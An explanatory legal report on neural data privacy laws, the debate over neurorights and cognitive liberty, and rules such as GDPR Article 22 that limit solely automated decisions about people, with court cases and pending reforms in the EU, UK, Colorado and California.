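### Neural data laws in the United States

Some American states instead added neural data to privacy laws that already imposed duties on companies and had officials to enforce them. Issar and colleagues count four that had done so by February 2026.

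| State and law | In force | Neural data comes from measuring | Main duty on companies | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, HB 24-1058 | August 2024 | Central or peripheral nervous system | Get consent before processing | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| California, SB 1223 | January 2025 | Central or peripheral nervous system | Let consumers limit how the company uses it | Privacy agency and attorney general |
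| Montana, SB 163 | October 2025 | Central or peripheral nervous system | Get express consent, often separately for each purpose and recipient | Attorney general |
| Connecticut, SB 1295 | July 2026 | Central nervous system only | Get consent, including for sale or targeted advertising | Attorney general |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves everywhere else. Connecticut's definition therefore doesn't cover a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm, but the other three could.

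Whether the laws apply depends on how a company learns about someone's mental state. Suppose a company wants to advertise sleeping pills to anxious customers. If it sells them an EEG headband, the recordings are neural data, but an estimate of their anxiety based on heart rate from a watch is not, although the company learns much the same thing. Other rules on health data may cover the watch, but the new provisions do not. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University who would prefer a broader right to cognitive liberty, told Spichak that any biometric data used to infer a person's mental state deserves more protection.

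Colorado's law has two further limits. Neural data counts as sensitive there only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, and a company that turns brain signals into a focus score may have no interest in identifying anyone. The state's privacy act also generally applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if they make money from selling data, so a small headset maker may be exempt. Connecticut now covers companies of nearly any size if they handle sensitive data.

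None of the four laws expressly gives people the right to sue over misuse of their neural data, and neither does Virginia's privacy law. Issar and colleagues wrote their survey to warn companies about legal risks, but they cite no enforcement cases. The provisions are recent, and the companies may be complying, but it is also hard for customers to find out where their recordings have gone.

More states may follow. Issar and colleagues list seven bills in Alabama, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont that would make consent a condition of collecting neural data. Minnesota's bill and one of Vermont's three would also restrict "consciousness bypass", the use of neurotechnology to influence people without their awareness. This restriction comes closest to Yuste's right to free will. The Illinois bill may matter most for enforcement because it would add neural data to the state's biometric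 privacy law, which lets individuals sue. Technology companies have already paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle face recognition claims under that law.

The United States has no federal law specifically on neural data. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't cover data from a headset sold as a wellness product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads customers about how it uses their data, but has a harder time acting against one that discloses in its terms that it sells the data. In September 2025 Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the MIND Act, which would have the FTC study neural data for a year and recommend a regulatory framework. The bill would create no new rights unless Congress or the FTC acted on those recommendations.

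### What international bodies can compel

In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted the first international standard on neurotechnology. It treats brain data as personal data if the data relates to an identifiable person, and it asks governments and companies to put safety and privacy first. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but members are expected to follow them, and the organisation can review their progress and publish its findings.

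UNESCO adopted a broader recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks states to require explicit consent, advises against non-medical use on children and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity. Member states must submit UNESCO recommendations to their national authorities and report on what they have done, but they don't have to pass a law. UNESCO cannot fine a company or order it to delete data. The United States, where Emotiv and Neuralink are based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

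The UN Human Rights Council asked its expert advisory committee in 2022 to study the issue, and the committee reported two years later. The UN's independent expert on privacy called for action on neural data in October 2025. JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025) reports that most countries still had no neurorights legislation at that point. In Latin America, a regional body of parliamentarians had drafted a model law in 2022. It includes an independent supervisor and ways for people to obtain redress, but it applies only in countries that adopt it.

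The most recent UN text is a report by the Secretary-General on neurotechnology in the justice system. Claudia Fuentes Julio, a senior human rights official, presented it to the General Assembly on 15 October 2026. The report warns that a court could admit recordings from a gaming headset as evidence against the wearer, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). The Secretary-General wants states to ban coercive uses and to require informed consent, scientific validation and independent oversight.

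His report cannot compel a state, court or company to act. It carries less weight than the 2022 resolution on a healthy environment because states have not voted for its contents. States also disagree about the subject. For example, one bill pending in Argentina in 2024 would have allowed courts to admit evidence from technology that infers mental activity.

### Are new rights needed?

Many human rights lawyers think existing rights already cover the dangers. Belisario and colleagues compare the case for neurorights to arguing that a new weapon changes the content of the right to life. Susie Alegre, a British human rights lawyer, told Spichak that asking for new rights implies that the existing ones don't apply, which gives companies and governments "a free pass". She would rather test existing rights in court first. The UN human rights office also emphasizes applying existing standards.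 The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz goes further and regards neurorights as rights inflation.

Supporters reply that existing rights have gaps. Yuste and two lawyers, Jared Genser and Stephanie Herrmann, argued this in detail in *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (2022). The foundation examined seven human rights treaties and concluded that they did not protect brain data well enough. It also surveyed the user agreements of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 gave the company rights over the customer's data that would let it sell the data to others. Yuste calls these agreements "predatory".

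The survey is good evidence that customers are badly protected, but it does not show that the cause is a missing right. Alegre says the main problem in the European Union, where privacy law is much stronger, is how hard it is to take a technology company to court. Yuste has suggested that some critics may receive money from industry, but the experts Spichak interviewed all told him they had taken none from neurotechnology companies. Ienca, who helped start the debate, now says he is agnostic about whether to create new rights or reinterpret old ones.

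Critics also say that campaigners exaggerate what the technology can do. J. Carlos Lara, who runs the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, says there is no agreement that the risks are current rather than speculative. Danielle Zaror, a law professor at the University of Chile, calls the premise of the Chilean legislation "science fiction". The Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnology and Human Rights*, an audit of the risks, cautions that researchers have tried many of the applications only in clinical settings, with very uneven results.

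The best answer to this criticism is that companies can keep recordings for decades and decoding methods will improve, so data that shows little today could be revealing later. Customers cannot meaningfully consent to that, because nobody yet knows what the recordings contain. This argument supports rules on consent, storage and resale. It gives much less support to a right to free will or to equal access to brain enhancement, which concern abilities that consumer devices do not have.

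Critics also fear that badly drafted laws will harm patients and research. They mainly criticise the Chilean bill, in the version that Belisario and colleagues analysed. Its definition of neurotechnology was so broad that it could have covered electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and the monitoring of patients under anaesthetic. It also required explicit consent in advance, which someone who has just had a stroke can't give. People who cannot consent because they cannot communicate would have been worst affected, since the bill could have denied them brain-computer interfaces that might let them communicate.

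These objections concern the drafting of one bill, and Congress could address most of them with a narrower definition, an exception for emergencies and a rule letting relatives or guardians consent. Yuste wants brain data protected like medical data, and medical law usually has such exceptions. The American state laws mostly avoid the problem because they regulate what companies do with consumers' data and leave medical treatment to other rules.

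## Has cognitive liberty become law anywhere?

No international human rights treaty lists cognitive liberty as a separate right. Campaigners put a version of it to the US Supreme Court in 2003, but the judges decided the case on other grounds. A defendant in England relied on it two years later but was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Some of its protections have become law under other names, such as the neural data provisions in American privacy statutes.

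### Two freedoms under one name

Cognitive liberty means control over one's own mind. It includes the freedom to alter one's own mental states, for example by meditating, taking a drug or wearing a device that stimulates the brain. It also includes freedom from having other people alter or read those states without permission. A student would rely on the first freedom to take an unprescribed stimulant before an exam, and on the second to refuse stimulants that a school required for attendance.

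The first half of cognitive liberty mostly requires governments to relax their drug laws. The second requires governments and companies not to interfere with people's minds, and the law already provides some of this protection by requiring consent to medical treatment.

Freedom of thought, an older right, overlaps with the second half. Supporters of cognitive liberty often say that freedom of thought protects what people think, while cognitive liberty also protects how they think. A report by a UNESCO bioethics committee (2021) has a section headed "Freedom of thought is not cognitive liberty".

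### From drug policy to brain devices

The term "cognitive liberty" comes from Richard Glen Boire, a lawyer, and Wrye Sententia, a neuroethicist, who ran the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics in Davis, California. Boire was publishing essays on the idea by 1999. In Boire (2003), *Forced Sanity*, the center says it aims to foster each person's right to think independently and to have "autonomy over his or her own brain chemistry". It argued that governments should not criminalize any mental state, and campaigned against drug laws. Timothy Leary, the psychologist who promoted LSD, had proposed nearly the same two rules in 1968: do not alter other people's consciousness, and do not stop them from altering their own.

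In *Neuroethical Considerations*, Sententia (2004) later applied the idea of cognitive liberty to technologies for improving human cognition. In 2014 two German legal scholars, Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, proposed making it a crime to severely interfere with another person's mental integrity by undermining their mental control or exploiting an existing mental weakness. The crime would cover direct interventions that weaken someone's memory or willpower, change their beliefs or provoke inappropriate emotions.

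Many countries already punish people who slip a drug into someone's drink. The proposed crime would also cover using a device that had the same effect without causing a physical injury, and would apply to private individuals and companies as well as the state. Unlike most versions of cognitive liberty, it has an identifiable offender and a court to try them. Its main flaw is the phrase about mental weakness, because a prosecutor would have to explain why a casino that courts compulsive gamblers isn't also guilty. The closest rule in force may be the EU's ban on certain manipulative AI systems, which carries fines for companies but does not create a crime.

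Nita Farahany's 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain* brought the idea to a much wider audience. In Shah's interview *Nita Farahany*, she calls for a new international human right to "self-determination of our brains and mental experiences". She told Spichak that the right would combine self-determination, freedom of thought and mental privacy.

### Sell v. United States

Charles Sell was a former dentist from Missouri with a long history of delusions. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud in 1997 and later with trying to murder an FBI agent and a former employee. In 1999 a magistrate found him mentally unfit to stand trial and sent him to a federal prison hospital. The staff there wanted to give him antipsychotic drugs, and he refused. Two lower courts found that he was not dangerous in the hospital but ruled that the government could medicate him by force to make him fit for trial.

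In December 2002, Boire's center filed a brief supporting Sell, arguing that forcing a mind-altering drug on someone amounts to "commandeering that person's mind" and violates freedom of thought. The center based that freedom on the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects speech. It relied on a 1969 case about pornography kept at home, in which the Supreme Court had condemned giving government "the power to control men's minds". According to Deaton's *Neuroscience and the In Corpore-ted First Amendment* (2006), the brief made the most comprehensive argument of this kind in the case. The government and two psychiatric associations opposed it, and the associations argued that the drugs liberate minds instead of restricting them.

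The judges ignored the argument. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003) does not mention freedom of thought or the First Amendment. It relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty without due process of law. The Court had already held in 1990 and 1992 that this liberty includes a significant interest in avoiding unwanted antipsychotic drugs. It now ruled that the government can medicate a defendant solely to make him fit for trial only if:

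1. important government interests are at stake, such as trying someone for a serious crime;
2. the drugs are substantially likely to make him fit for trial and substantially unlikely to have side effects that would undermine his defense;
3. less intrusive treatments are unlikely to work as well;
4. the drugs are medically appropriate for him.

The Court expected such cases to be rare. It set aside the order against Sell by six votes to three, partly because the medical experts had focused on whether he was dangerous and had not properly considered how the drugs might affect his trial. The three dissenters thought he had appealed too early, and they did not discuss his rights. In 2005 he was still refusing the drugs.

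The ruling gave Sell most of what he wanted but did little for cognitive liberty. It protects an interest in refusing medical treatment, which the government can override, for example when a prisoner is dangerous. It restricts only the government, so it would not stop a company from misusing brain data. It also gives no support to people who want to take a drug that the law prohibits.

The ruling may also have made the First Amendment argument harder to win. Before the ruling, a federal appeals court had considered such an argument from another defendant, Gomes. The Supreme Court sent his case back for reconsideration, and the trial judge applied the new test and ordered the medication without referring to the First Amendment, as Deaton recounts.

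Deaton, a psychiatrist with a law degree, thinks the center overstated its case. A forced injection invades the body, and the Constitution already protects people against that. To show that something more was at stake, the center had to argue that psychiatrists were controlling Sell's thoughts, and there is no evidence that antipsychotics can do this. In the theory he favors, psychosis makes unimportant ideas seem very important because the brain releases dopamine at the wrong times. His argument is a good reply to the charge of censorship. But Sell's lawyers also objected to the state changing how he thought, whatever he ended up thinking, and the drugs were meant to do that.

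### The Brighton drug laboratory

Casey Hardison, an American chemist, claimed the other half of cognitive liberty, the freedom to alter one's own mind, in an English criminal court. Police arrested him in 2004 for making LSD and two other psychedelic drugs. He represented himself and argued that Britain's drug laws violated his cognitive liberty. He said this liberty was protected by Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

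The trial judge rejected "each and every one" of his human rights arguments, and a jury convicted him in 2005. The Court of Appeal refused him permission to appeal, relying partly on the UN drug conventions, which oblige states to control these substances. He also failed in the House of Lords and the European Court of Human Rights.

Hardison was a very poor test case, since making drugs for sale has little to do with controlling one's own mind. But the same drug conventions would apply to someone who used drugs alone at home.

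### An absolute right that courts rarely apply

Freedom of thought is much better established in law than cognitive liberty. The Universal Declaration, the 1966 treaty on civil and political rights and the European Convention all protect it. Governments can restrict most rights, including public religious practice, if they have a good enough reason, but they cannot restrict what a person thinks or believes in private. Lawyers call this inner sphere the *forum internum*, and Blasi Casagran, in *Neurotechnology and Human Rights in Europe* (2025), notes that not even national security can justify an intrusion into it.

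Courts have rarely applied the right to freedom of thought, because for most of history nobody could directly read or alter another person's mind. In 1942 Justice Frank Murphy of the US Supreme Court wrote that even "the most tyrannical government is powerless to control the inward workings of the mind". *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, a Columbia Law Review article, says that American courts have not developed explicit doctrines that directly protect freedom of thought. In one of the few cases to invoke it, the Supreme Court refused in 1952 to treat broadcasts on public transport in Washington as interference with passengers' freedom of thought.

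The absolute protection of freedom of thought may also make judges cautious. If a government can never justify interfering with thought, a court has to be careful about what it counts as interference, because schools and advertisers change people's minds all the time. A right that allows exceptions is easier to apply. The European Court of Human Rights has protected mental health under the right to respect for private life, which governments can limit for good reason. The court has not yet ruled on a case about recording or intercepting brain activity, and Blasi Casagran calls using freedom of thought against neurotechnology "uncharted territory".

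In October 2021, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, proposed four elements of the right to freedom of thought (Shaheed 2021, *Freedom of thought*): people need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may impermissibly alter their thoughts, and states should create conditions in which people can think freely. The first three resemble the second half of cognitive liberty, but none of the four amounts to a right to take drugs.

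The advance copy released by the United Nations (2021) applies the right to torture, surveillance, education, mental health, new technology and attempts to change people's sexual orientation. Shaheed urged UN human rights bodies to clarify what the right covers, including through a general comment, an official interpretation of a treaty by the committee that monitors it. General comments are not strictly binding, but lawyers and judges often cite them. His own report cannot compel anyone to act. Words like "impermissibly" also leave open the hardest question, which is how to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

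Narrower rules may protect people sooner. Since 2022, EU product safety law has covered brain stimulators sold for non-medical purposes. Blasi Casagran describes these rules as the first binding ones of their kind in the world. They address psychological risks and long-term effects on the brain, but it is unclear whether they cover a device that reveals or manipulates someone's thoughts.

### Is it too broad to enact?

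A legislature that enacted the first half of cognitive liberty, as Boire and Sententia understood it, would have to repeal much of its drug law or write an exception broader than the right itself. Judges face a similar problem. *Cognitive Compelling Interests* warns that if a court accepted a patient's right to take MDMA as part of mental health treatment, opponents would immediately ask whether everyone has a right to take any drug for any purpose.

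The article proposes working out in advance which public interests could override the right, and suggests five that American courts already recognize: protecting children, public health, preventing addiction, the privacy of the home and public safety. Without such limits, it warns, companies could use cognitive liberty to attack regulation, much as American employers in the early twentieth century used freedom of contract to get labor laws struck down. For example, a social media company might argue that a law against addictive design interferes with its users' freedom to shape their own minds. Supporters of the law could also invoke the right, arguing that addiction takes away people's control over their minds.

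The parts of cognitive liberty that have become law are much narrower than the full idea. Neural data provisions regulate recordings, and Chile's amendment mentions brain activity. Academic versions have narrowed too. Ienca and Andorno included cognitive liberty among their four neurorights in 2017, but by Blasi Casagran's account they mainly meant protection from coerced or non-consensual uses of neurotechnology. This suggests, but does not prove, that breadth has been an obstacle. Drug reform was also unpopular with most governments, and no scandal comparable to the one over Abigail Roberson's portrait forced a legislature to act. The legal scholar David Pozen, whom *Cognitive Compelling Interests* cites, blames the failure of early constitutional challenges to American drug laws largely on trivial mistakes, such as lawyers forfeiting arguments.

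A broader right also has an advantage, because Farahany's version would cover a watch that estimates anxiety, which the American neural data provisions leave out. Bublitz, who argued for a right to mental self-determination long before neurorights were widely known, criticizes the neurorights proposals partly for "neuroexceptionalism", the assumption that the brain needs special rules.

Some defenders of cognitive liberty argue that it doesn't need its own statute. They see it as a principle that underlies freedom of thought, expression and religion and helps judges decide what those rights cover. Warren and Brandeis made a similar argument for privacy in 1890, and American courts eventually accepted it. Blasi Casagran thinks judges could treat cognitive liberty as an aspect of freedom of thought, though she also wants European law to recognize it explicitly.

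Suppose an employer makes its drivers wear a headband that detects drowsiness, and one of them sues. The driver would probably lose under a narrow reading of freedom of thought, because sleepiness is not a thought. If the court interpreted the right in light of cognitive liberty, the right could also protect mental states, and the driver might win. But the driver's lawyer would almost certainly raise privacy as well, and the judges could decide the case on that ground without mentioning freedom of thought, as the Supreme Court did when it decided Sell v. United States on due process grounds.

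## Can people insist that a human decide?

With three exceptions, EU law prohibits companies and public authorities from leaving an important decision about someone entirely to a computer. It does not give people a general right to have a human decide. The rule is now Article 22 of the GDPR and goes back to a French law of 1978, but courts and regulators hardly applied it for most of the time since then.

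### A French rule becomes European

In March 1974 *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, called SAFARI, to link official files on the population through a single identification number. The newspaper's headline joked about hunting the French. The government appointed a commission to study the problem, and its work led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978.

The law barred courts from basing any assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. But government offices and private companies could use such a profile, as long as it was not the only basis for the decision.

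The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended a version of the looser rule to every member state. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and rested solely on an automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. When the European Commission explained the proposal in 1992, it warned that a computer's output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker might give it too much weight. The directive did little about that danger, because Article 15 covered only decisions made without human involvement.

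Countries also applied Article 15 differently. Belgium banned such decisions, with exceptions, while in the United Kingdom people had to write to a company to demand that it not make them. Few people write to a bank in advance to object to automated decisions. In 2017 the legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave called the article rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to circumvent.

### Article 22, clause by clause

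Suppose a woman in Lyon applies online for a car loan, and the bank's software refuses her within seconds.

Article 22(1) applies if there is a decision about the woman, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. Losing a state benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. A film recommendation would not qualify. The refusal she received meets all three conditions.

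**The exceptions.** Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision in three situations:

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, as some laws against tax evasion do;
- the person has explicitly consented.

The bank would probably rely on the contract exception. European regulators read it narrowly in guidelines they finished in 2018. In their view, a company cannot call full automation necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to make the shortlist. A bank that handles a few dozen loan applications a day would find this harder to argue. Relying on consent would be no easier, because consent must be freely given, and an applicant who can't get a loan any other way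 has little choice.

**The safeguards.** If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) lets the woman obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She could explain, for example, that her income fell last year because she was on maternity leave. The regulators' guidelines say that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, including anything she adds. The reviewer can still refuse her. (The separate duty to explain automated decisions has its own history and its own court cases.)

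Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin. These decisions require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

Article 22's opening words, a "right not to be subject" to something, could mean that a company may go ahead until someone objects, as in the old British law, or that it may not start unless an exception applies. The regulators chose the second reading, and the EU's Court of Justice later agreed. This reading makes Article 22 a ban, so it also protects people who have never heard of it.

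### How a nominal reviewer gets round the rule

The bank can also try to avoid Article 22 altogether by having a loan officer confirm each refusal and claiming that a person made the decision. If that claim holds, the bank needs no exception, and the applicant has no right under Article 22 to have someone review the refusal. An officer who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The applicant can't tell from the refusal letter whether the officer read her file.

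According to the regulators' guidelines, a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". If an employee routinely applies the software's results without really influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated. But these are guidelines, and they don't help anyone unless someone investigates.

Public bodies have used the same argument. When the pandemic stopped A-level exams in England in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to standardise the grades that teachers proposed, lowering nearly 40% of them. Ofqual maintained that no automated decision-making took place because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Student protests led the government to abandon the model's grades within days, and no court ever decided whether Ofqual was right about Article 22.

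### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks, shops and phone companies. A woman known in the court papers as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her more about her data and to delete some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, and said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

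If that argument had worked, it would have left a gap in OQ's legal protection. The lender made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA knew but said it had not made a decision.

On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges read "decision" broadly, partly because a narrow reading would have let companies avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having one company calculate the score and another act on it. They also confirmed that Article 22 bans such decisions in principle, and that people do not have to invoke the ban individually.

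The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by pointing to a human who relies on a machine's output. It also moves the duty to comply to the company that runs the machine, which is usually better able to explain and correct it. SCHUFA has no loan contract with the people it scores, so it needs a different exception to the ban on such decisions, most likely a national law.

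"Draws strongly" is still a vague test. The same score could be an unlawful decision at one bank and only a piece of information at another, depending on how each uses it. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers had told it the score was important but usually not decisive on its own. An applicant would struggle to prove otherwise, because the lender holds the evidence.

The Court of Justice left it to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether Germany's law on scoring was a valid exception. The judges there already doubted that it was. The German cabinet approved a draft replacement in February 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed that November before parliament had passed it.

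The EU has since avoided this problem for loans. A 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for human intervention whenever a credit check "involves" automated processing, so a bank can't escape the rule by adding a loan officer.

### Drivers, couriers and regulators

After Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud, drivers went to court in the Netherlands over whether the human review was only nominal. Uber said that software flagged suspicious behaviour, but its risk team investigated and two employees had to agree before it closed an account. An Amsterdam court accepted this explanation in 2021.

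On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human intervention in Uber's dismissals of drivers amounted to little more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown what the employees who reviewed the cases were qualified to assess or what they had weighed, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. The reasoning matters beyond Uber because the court put the burden of proof on the company. Two people had looked at each case, but Uber also needed evidence that they could have reached a different result and had considered doing so.

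The court also ruled that Article 22 covered several other automated systems at Uber and at Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. Ola's systems included a fraud probability score, an earnings profile that affected which jobs drivers got, and automatic deductions from their pay. These rulings broadened what counts as a significant effect, since no single deduction costs a driver much.

The drivers mainly won information about how the systems had treated them. Uber did not hand over enough of it, and in October 2023 a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for the delay. By then the right had been fully enforced, but it is less clear that it was used. A drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that helps gig workers obtain their data, had backed the cases, and an individual driver would have found it hard to keep such a dispute going for three years.

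Regulators have also imposed penalties, most clearly in Italy. In 2021 its data protection authority fined the food delivery companies Foodinho (part of Glovo) €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million. Both used software to decide which couriers got work. The authority found, among other things, that Foodinho had no procedure for couriers to get a human to intervene or to contest decisions, including decisions to exclude them from work.

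Foodinho did not fix the problem. In October 2022 a 26-year-old courier died in a road accident in Florence while making deliveries, and the company then sent an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account because he had failed to comply with its terms. The authority opened a new investigation and fined the company €5 million in 2024. All three fines also covered other violations, such as giving couriers poor information, so it is impossible to tell how much of each was for the missing human review. But the second Foodinho case suggests that the earlier fine of €2.6 million was not enough to make the company introduce human review.

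### Britain loosens the rule, and platform workers get a stronger one

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. Companies can now make most significant decisions by software alone on the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, without needing one of the three exceptions. But they must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old ban survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

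For an ordinary loan, this changes less than it seems to, because applicants in both Britain and the EU can ask for a human to review a refusal. The difference is larger for a company like SCHUFA, which has no contract with the people it scores. In the EU, such a company needs a law that authorises the scoring or people's explicit consent, but in Britain it can argue that it has a legitimate interest in calculating the score.

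The British act is clearer than the GDPR on nominal reviewers. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and companies must consider how far they relied on profiling when judging whether involvement was meaningful. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful, which could close the loophole or widen it.

The EU's 2024 directive on platform work protects people who find work through apps. Unlike the GDPR, it does not limit this protection to decisions made "solely" by software. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Workers can ask the platform to review the decision, and it must reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it. The platform may not punish them for doing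 so, which addresses a concern the GDPR does not mention, that employees who keep overruling the system may worry about their own jobs.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a country does so, a courier there generally cannot rely on it against a private company, because directives bind governments, not businesses.

### The Commission's proposal for Article 22

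While the EU strengthened the rule for couriers, the European Commission proposed weakening it for most other people. In November 2025 it published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law that it presented as simplification. Article 22, which now opens with a right, would instead state that a company may make a significant decision by software alone only if one of the three exceptions applies.

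The campaign group European Digital Rights objected that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions (EDRi (2026)). The two versions allow the same decisions, since "only if" and "not unless" are logically equivalent. The wording could still influence judges in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly.

The bigger change was to the contract exception, which the Commission wanted to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by software alone. A bank could then refuse car loans automatically even if its staff could easily assess them by hand. Loans, insurance and jobs all involve contracts, so this could cover most of the private-sector decisions that people care about. Applicants would keep the right to ask for a human afterwards, but companies would have much less reason to involve one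 beforehand.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text because it appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. By April, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the country chairing the talks had a compromise that it said kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The next draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, restored the "right not to be subject" and moved the idea about contracts from the article to recital 38, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the law.

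Supporters of looser rules were disappointed. Mikolaj Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the contract clause the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22 and regrets that it remains only in a recital. He also objects that the draft assigns the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, to specify criteria for decisions under the article. He thinks those regulators' strict readings made reform necessary.

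His disappointment may be premature. Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, but judges use them to interpret articles. The contract exception depends on the meaning of one word, "necessary", and under the May draft a bank could cite recital 38 as evidence that lawmakers did not want the availability of human staff to count against the bank. Businesses may therefore still get much of what they wanted from the change, even though campaigners kept the form of the right.

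The proposal is not yet law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Reports of the deal focused on cookies, the definition of personal data and AI training. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Parliament planned to settle its own position in February, according to Tomas Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Two parliamentary committees share the work, and one of the two lead negotiators, the Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand, has been openly sceptical of the package. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* of members' positions covers more than 1,000 privacy amendments. Final talks between the institutions can begin only after Parliament has agreed a position, as Lexie White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The 2016 text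 of Article 22 applies until those talks end.

The EU's AI Act includes a related protection, which has also been delayed. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but Barczentewicz notes that a deal in May 2026 postponed those obligations to December 2027. Even then, the rule will place duties on the companies that make and use the software, but it will not let a rejected applicant demand that a person reconsider.

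### Colorado and California

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. Colorado came closest to a broad state version with its AI act. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, with stated reservations. The act covered "consequential" decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Someone who received an unfavourable decision could correct wrong data and appeal, and the appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible". The state's attorney general would enforce the act, and individuals could not sue under it.

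The act was due to take effect in February 2026. Technology companies lobbied against it, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026. Legislators repealed and replaced it before that date, so no one ever used the 2024 right.

The replacement, due to take effect in January 2027, keeps human review but requires it only where it is "commercially reasonable". Under the 2024 wording, a company had to offer review if it could provide a reviewer, and almost any company can. Under the new wording, the review must also make business sense. If a proper review takes half an hour, a lender that refuses 50,000 small loans a year would need 2,500 hours to review a tenth of them, more than a full-time employee works in a year. The lender could argue that this costs more than the loans would earn. The phrase does have legal meaning, since American courts have long experience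 of applying it to business contracts. But it makes the right weakest for small, numerous decisions, which companies are most likely to automate.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, and companies get time to fix a violation before they face a penalty. A company could therefore wait for a complaint before setting up any review. That may be acceptable while companies are learning the rules, but it does little for applicants they have already rejected.

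The first of California's two sets of rules comes from its privacy agency, which voters created in 2020. The rules, completed in September 2025, let consumers opt out of automated technology in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply. The agency and the attorney general enforce the rules, and individuals can't sue.

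California's regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helps a human decide, but the agency dropped this after businesses objected. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is one of the most precise definitions in force, and an employee who confirms 400 refusals a day would probably not meet it. A business can also refuse an opt-out request if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Many Californians will therefore be able to have a human review a decision, but not to insist that a human make it in the first place.

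The second set concerns work. In 2025 the legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad and would cover harmless tools. In 2026 California enacted a law against firing by software alone. Its central idea is close to the EU's rule for platform workers, but it shares the weakness of Article 22, because a manager who signs whatever the software recommends is still a human in the process. Much therefore depends on how closely the state examines what the manager did.

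| Law | Which decisions | What the person gets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
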